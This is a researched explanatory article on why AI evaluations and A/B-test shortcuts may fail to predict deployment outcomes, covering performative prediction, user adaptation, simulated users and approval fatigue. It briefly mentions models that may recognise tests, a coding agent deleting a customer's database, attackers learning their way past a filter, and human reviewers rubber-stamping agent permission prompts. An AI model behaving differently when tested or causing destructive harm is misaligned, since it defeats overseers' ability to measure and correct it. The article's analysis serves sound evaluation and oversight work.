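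Large evaluation gains are also the most likely to stop predicting real outcomes, because teams may learn to raise the grader's scores without helping customers. Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per round and a 10% limit. From the seventh round, true evaluation gains beyond 2 points no longer improved the real outcome. The simulated company kept releasing about 19 changes a round, and 31% of them did harm. A statistical monitor of the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

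The solution is to run A/B tests on some of the changes that the rule would release, chosen at random so that these audits are representative of all releases. When the simulated company audited 40% of releases, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four rounds. Before the break, the rule saves about 29 A/B tests per round, and the audits use about eight of those. The audits don't delay releases, because the company can release each change to most users and withhold it from a comparison group.

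### The test on Upworthy's headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from A/B tests by Upworthy, a US media site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. Matias, Munger and colleagues made these tests public in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (2021), and warned in a 2024 *Author Correction* that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in up to 7,004 of them. Schultzberg used part of the archive, excluded tests from the affected period and those with too few views, and kept one headline change from each of 183 tests.

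The evaluation was an AI model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly a headline told readers what they would get. The real outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both effects were measured reliably enough (0.93 and 0.74) that a strong relationship would have been visible despite the noise. Even after correction, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. At a 10% risk, the threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible gain is 100, so every change needed an A/B test under the rule.

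This decision was right but easy. A headline can attract clicks by withholding the point, so there was little reason to expect clarity to predict clicks. The test shows that the rule does not rely on an uninformative evaluation. The paper includes no real case in which the rule released a change, so the evidence that the rule keeps harm below the limit comes from proofs and simulations.

### Are past and future changes of one kind?

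Schultzberg says the paper's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as past changes. Mixing different kinds of change can create a relationship that exists within none of them. Suppose prompt edits lower both the evaluation score and the real outcome by 3 points on average, while model swaps raise both by 3, and within each kind the two effects are unrelated. If each effect has a variance of 1 around its average, the squared correlation between the two effects across all changes is 0.81. This correlation reflects only that model swaps do better than prompt edits, so it is useless for choosing between two prompts.

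*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest real evidence for AI agents. The bank Nubank released about ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, and versions with fewer failures in the evaluation had more satisfied customers. This is encouraging, but later versions built on earlier ones, so they are not independent changes. Nubank also used the evaluation to discard weak versions before any customer saw them. Schultzberg shows that such screening can badly distort the correction for noise. In one example, using a log containing only changes with above-average scores, the estimated squared correlation is 1 when the true value is 0.6.

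Nubank's results for other agents suggest the relationship does not carry over from one product to another. For a debt-management agent, evaluation failures fell by 3.5 percentage points and customer satisfaction rose by 40 points. For a credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 percentage points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points. Each agent had its own evaluation, so the company would need a separate log for each.

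*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experts from 15 online platforms, reports that short experiments predict long-term effects well only within one class of experiment, and that these predictions can go out of date. In one participant's example, a platform finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. In medicine, a predictor has weakened without any gaming. Buyse and colleagues report that in ten older trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a drug's effect on the time until the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. The figure was 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials, by which time patients had more treatments available after progression.

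A company can test part of the assumption by fitting the relationship separately for each kind of change, or by predicting past changes that it left out of the calculation. If each kind has too few examples, the company can use data from the other kinds as well. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) does this for classes of cancer drug, and estimates from the data how much each class should draw on the others. But these checks depend on knowing which kinds to compare. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five followed a weaker relationship, but the analysis did not identify which ones. The estimated correlation was about right, yet 26% of released changes did harm, against a limit of 10%.

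How a team develops a change can also make it unlike the changes in the log. If a team writes ten equally good prompts and submits the one with the highest score, noise of 1 point makes that prompt look about 1.5 points better than it is. To be comparable, the log would have to contain changes that teams selected in the same way.

### Rare releases and severe harms

Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, but many still have too few long ones to learn a reliable relationship. A developer that releases six new models a year would need 33 years to collect the 200 pairs in Schultzberg's example, and the first models would have little in common with the last. Williams and colleagues obtained 27 comparisons from three changes of model by counting nine kinds of misbehaviour separately. But all nine share a model, simulator and users, so one fault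 can affect them all. A new model may also recognise tests more often than its predecessor, which would distort the comparison much as an uneven grader does.

Severe harms are too rare to measure reliably in A/B tests. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database in one session per million, and a typical change raises or lowers that rate by a fifth. With a million sessions in each group, an A/B test would have a reliability of about 0.02, meaning that only 2% of the variation in measured effects would reflect true differences between changes. Even if the evaluation explained 60% of the true variation, it would explain only about 1% of the measured variation. Raising the reliability to 0.5 would take 50 million sessions per group for every change in the log.

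The rule also limits the probability that a change makes the outcome worse without accounting for how much worse, so a slight drop in customer satisfaction counts as much as a disaster. A developer could set a stricter limit for dangerous changes, but in the running example a 0.1% limit puts the threshold at 7.2 points, which only about one change in 700 would reach. The calculation also relies on the extreme tail of the bell curve, and 200 logged changes are too few to check that tail.

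Evaluation results can more easily justify rejecting a change, because a wrong rejection usually causes only a delay or a lost improvement. With a 30% limit on wrongly rejecting a helpful change, the company in the example could reject anything that lowers the evaluation score by more than 1.3 points. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using evaluations to filter out weak ideas before an A/B test. Only about 12% of Spotify's tests end with the release of a successful change, so even a mediocre filter could save a lot of time. For a model that might do severe harm, a bad evaluation result can likewise justify holding back the release, even if there are too few past releases to show how reliable a good result is.

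## What if deployment changes the people and the data the system meets?

In an invented example, a hospital's software predicts each patient's risk of a complication and sounds an alarm if the prediction is above 30%. One group of patients has a risk of 40% without treatment. The alarm sounds, doctors treat these patients, and their risk falls to 20%.

A year later, the hospital retrains the model on its latest records. Only 20% of the group had the complication, so the new model predicts 20% and the alarm doesn't go off. Doctors no longer treat these patients, and the risk returns to 40%. Retraining on the next year's records would set the alarm off again, and the cycle would repeat as long as the hospital kept retraining.

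A developer of coding agents can make the same mistake. Suppose a classifier sends a command to a human reviewer whenever it predicts more than a 5% chance of damage. One type of command does damage 10% of the time without review, but 1% of the time when a reviewer can correct it. A classifier retrained on these logs will predict a 1% chance of damage for that type and stop sending those commands to a reviewer. Unlike in the selective labels problem, the logs include every command's outcome, but all of these outcomes occurred with a review.

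### Stable models and the best model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In Pearl's notation, this is the distribution under do(θ). A model's "performative risk" is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

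PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ measures the error on a case Z. The "performatively optimal" model has the lowest performative risk. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this model's deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

These can be different models, as a loan version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-flip example shows. When a bank charged everyone the same interest, 70% of a risky group defaulted. The bank now sets interest according to predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the group's default rate. In a second group of equal size, 30% defaulted when interest was the same for everyone, and each percentage point of predicted risk below 50% now subtracts 0.2 points from the default rate.

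| Model | Prediction for the risky group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and soon to 75%, where it stays. The optimal model overstates the risk because the resulting higher interest pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This model is optimal only in minimising prediction error, and borrowers would be better off with a less accurate one.

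Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. The hospital's alarm violates the second condition, because raising the prediction from 30% to 31% halves the risk. No prediction is stable, since any figure above 30% leads to a risk of 20% and any other figure leads to a risk of 40%.

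Stable and optimal models lie close together under similar conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can be far apart in general. A developer can check whether a deployed model is stable using that model's own data. To check that it is optimal, the developer would have to know how people would react to every alternative, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They add that a developer who can simulate the reaction accurately could search for the best model without deploying any. But the basic theory assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first, whereas real users remember the previous one.

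### Deployment as a causal domain shift

Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models with one another. To ask whether a hospital should use an alarm at all, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, add a variable D for whether anyone acts on the predictions:

- Not deployed (D = 0): features → outcome, and features → prediction
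- Deployed (D = 1): the same arrows, plus prediction → outcome

The model's parameters θ also have an arrow to the prediction, and the features and the outcome may have hidden common causes. Boeken and colleagues define three quantities:

- the deployment effect, E[Y | do(D = 1, θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)];
- the retraining effect, which is the change in the average outcome when new parameters replace the old ones in a deployed system;
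- the baseline prediction, E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], which is the expected outcome for a patient with features X if nobody acts on a prediction.

For the hospital's group, these are −20 points, +20 points and 40%. The alarm should use the baseline prediction, which deployment does not change.

Records of features and outcomes from before deployment are enough to estimate the baseline prediction. But Boeken and colleagues prove that those records cannot determine the deployment effect, and that records from after deployment alone cannot determine any of the three. To fill these gaps, the hospital needs what they call a "domain pivot". This is a set of variables that includes the features and, once known, makes the outcome independent of which model is in use, if any. If the alarm affects patients only through their treatment, and nothing unrecorded influences both treatment and outcome, then features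 and treatment together are a pivot. Writing z for the treatment,

E[Y | X, new setting] = Σ E[Y | X, z, old setting] × P(z | X, new setting)

The hospital can learn the last term without deploying the alarm. It shows the prediction to one doctor and records the treatment that doctor would choose, while a second doctor, who has not seen the prediction, decides the actual treatment. After deployment, it can ask doctors which treatment they intend before showing them the prediction.

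Suppose doctors had always treated one in ten patients in the group, picked without regard to risk, so that 38% had the complication. In the trial with two doctors, those who see the alarm would treat nine in ten. The forecast complication rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%, so the deployment effect is −16 points. The same method corrects the retraining. The rate in the new records is 22%, but doctors say they would have treated only one in ten without the alarm, which gives a baseline prediction of 38%, so the alarm keeps sounding for this group.

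With many features, Boeken and colleagues use "repeated regression":

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the features and the treatment, using data from the old setting.
2. Use it to fill in an outcome for each case in the new setting, where only features and treatments are known.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the filled-in outcomes from the features alone.

They tested this only on simulated data with an alarm like the hospital's. They estimated that deployment would lower the rate of bad outcomes by 0.47 and that naive retraining would raise it by 0.47. But as they define the simulation, treatment is given only in response to an alarm, so the data from before deployment contain no treated cases. This violates the paper's own positivity condition, and the formula can't produce the estimated reduction from such data without a further assumption about how well the treatment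 works.

Doctors may also stop acting as they said they would. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67% of patients with the condition but sounded for 18% of all hospital patients. Doctors who take an alarm seriously in its first week may ignore it after a few months of false warnings.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

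A hospital may miss such problems even if it checks whether the predictions remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hospital that treats everyone with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy decides to reserve it for patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

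In a made-up example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the second group, which halves their survival and helps nobody. Yet the model now appears better at telling survivors from non-survivors. If the groups are equally large, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

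A helpful model can appear to get worse. Suppose the patients who set off the hospital's alarm are compared with an equally large group whose risk is 10%. Treatment brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the same measure falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also study calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. They prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatments, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The proof assumes that doctors treated either everyone or no one before deployment. They recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

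### How users change their requests and supervision

People who use a language model or an image generator also adapt to it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which people wrote prompts to reproduce a picture with a randomly assigned image generator. Those with DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than those with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

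A replay with fixed histories would capture only the first part. The experiment measured how similar the pictures were, so it doesn't show that replay would miss half of a change in misbehaviour. Each person took part for at most 25 minutes, so the experiment also leaves out slower learning. DALL-E 3 lost 58% of the improvement when GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts, so an AI model may be a poor substitute for users' own adaptation.

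People may also bring different work to a system over several months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to 20%. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. A test that copied October's mix of tasks would have given too little weight to running software, where a mistake could affect a live system. The study doesn't show how much of the shift any particular model caused, since the product and its users also changed.

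Supervision can weaken even if nobody changes a setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, which suggests that habit is part of the explanation.

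Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's data, they interrupt around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Instead of approving actions in advance, they may be watching the agent and stepping in. A test that records only whether automatic approval is on would count this as less supervision.

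### Who uses the system, and how

An overall figure can stay the same while every kind of user changes. Suppose that before a release, half of a coding agent's sessions come from new users, who approve everything automatically in 20% of their sessions, and half from experienced users, who do so in 40%. The release attracts many newcomers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions from new users | 50% | 80% |
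| Automatic approval, new users | 20% | 25% |
| Automatic approval, experienced users | 40% | 50% |
| Automatic approval, all sessions | 30% | 30% |

With s for each group's share of sessions and r for its rate of automatic approval,

total change = Σ r_before × (s_after − s_before) + Σ s_after × (r_after − r_before)

The first sum, −6 points, is the effect of who uses the agent. The second, +6 points, is the effect of how they use it. The developer could have predicted only the first effect by reweighting old data, and only if it had known who would sign up.

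Both kinds of change probably occurred in Claude Code. In Anthropic's sample, the fastest-growing occupations outside software were management, sales and law. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for experts. An influx of novices could therefore shorten the agent's average run even if nobody changed their habits.

The rise in automatic approval with experience could mean that people change as they use the system, or that the heaviest users preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was an exceptionally heavy user. To separate the two explanations, a developer can follow the same people over time. It can also compare this month's newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same number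 of sessions, though the two groups may still be different kinds of people. The clearest answer comes from randomly giving some existing users the new version, as Jahani and colleagues did with newly recruited participants.

### How faithful are simulated users?

Simulated users would let a developer study reactions before any real person has the product. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people playing the customer, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. They also scored how closely each simulator resembled people, from 0 to 100, based on its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

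Asking a model to simulate users more realistically may not help. When Zhou and colleagues described real customers' habits in GPT-5-mini's instructions, some of its traits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a more promising approach, in which researchers trained models on real users' messages. Assistants did substantially worse with these simulated users, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative ones had hidden. But a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tried also lowered the agent's success rate, apparently because the simulators followed their instructions poorly.

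A simulator's errors can also differ between groups of users. Seshadri and colleagues compared agents' success with real and simulated customers at each level of difficulty. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for participants in India. A simulator checked against a product's current users could therefore be less accurate for the new users a release attracts.

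Checking a user simulator is difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring a particular agent. They then tried four existing sets of checks. None caught more than six of the faults, and one caught none. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking. The team's own checks caught all ten, but the team had also designed the faults. When they tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best at all three goals: ranking agents correctly, matching users' overall behaviour and preserving each user's aims.

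These studies test whether a simulator resembles people as they are now, not whether it can predict how the same people will behave after months with a new agent. Many simulated users can't give up on the product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench fixes the customer's goal in advance, so the customer can't decide against it. Such a test can't show which users will leave, or which tasks they will stop giving to the agent.

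### Which reactions can a developer estimate before release?

Earlier releases are the most direct evidence of how the next one will change what users ask, if the releases are similar. A developer can compare what the same users asked before and after each previous update, and use the average change to adjust its forecast. But it may have only a few comparable releases, and other events may have affected users at the same time. If the last three models were all chatbots, the developer can't learn from them what people will ask of its first model that can spend money.

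A pilot can measure early reactions to the new system, especially if the developer chooses the participating teams at random. But a three-week pilot can't show the trust or fatigue that develops over a year. Schwartz and colleagues include field tests and studies over time in their framework because problems such as over-reliance build up over many interactions. A pilot can also miss effects that appear only when many people use a system at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app whose recommended route becomes congested because so many drivers take it. If a pilot sent only ten cars that way, the app's forecast would look correct.

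Attackers also react to the deployed system. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of 100 known attacks. Once attackers find the other five and share them, the filter may block very little, even though the test result was accurate. Before release, the developer can hire testers to probe the filter repeatedly and adapt to its responses, which gives a better estimate than replaying old attacks. The testers may still miss attacks that a much larger number of outsiders find later.

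A developer that can't forecast a reaction can still calculate how strong the reaction would have to be to change the decision. In the approval example, the agent acts unsafely in 11% of sessions without approval, and reviewers stop half of these actions. Suppose an automatic check could replace the reviewers and bring the rate down to 7%. Human approval is safer as long as reviewers stop more than 36% of unsafe actions, because 11% × (1 − 0.36) is about 7%. The company can't know before release whether fatigue will push reviewers below that level, but it can test them regularly afterwards by planting commands that look dangerous but do nothing.
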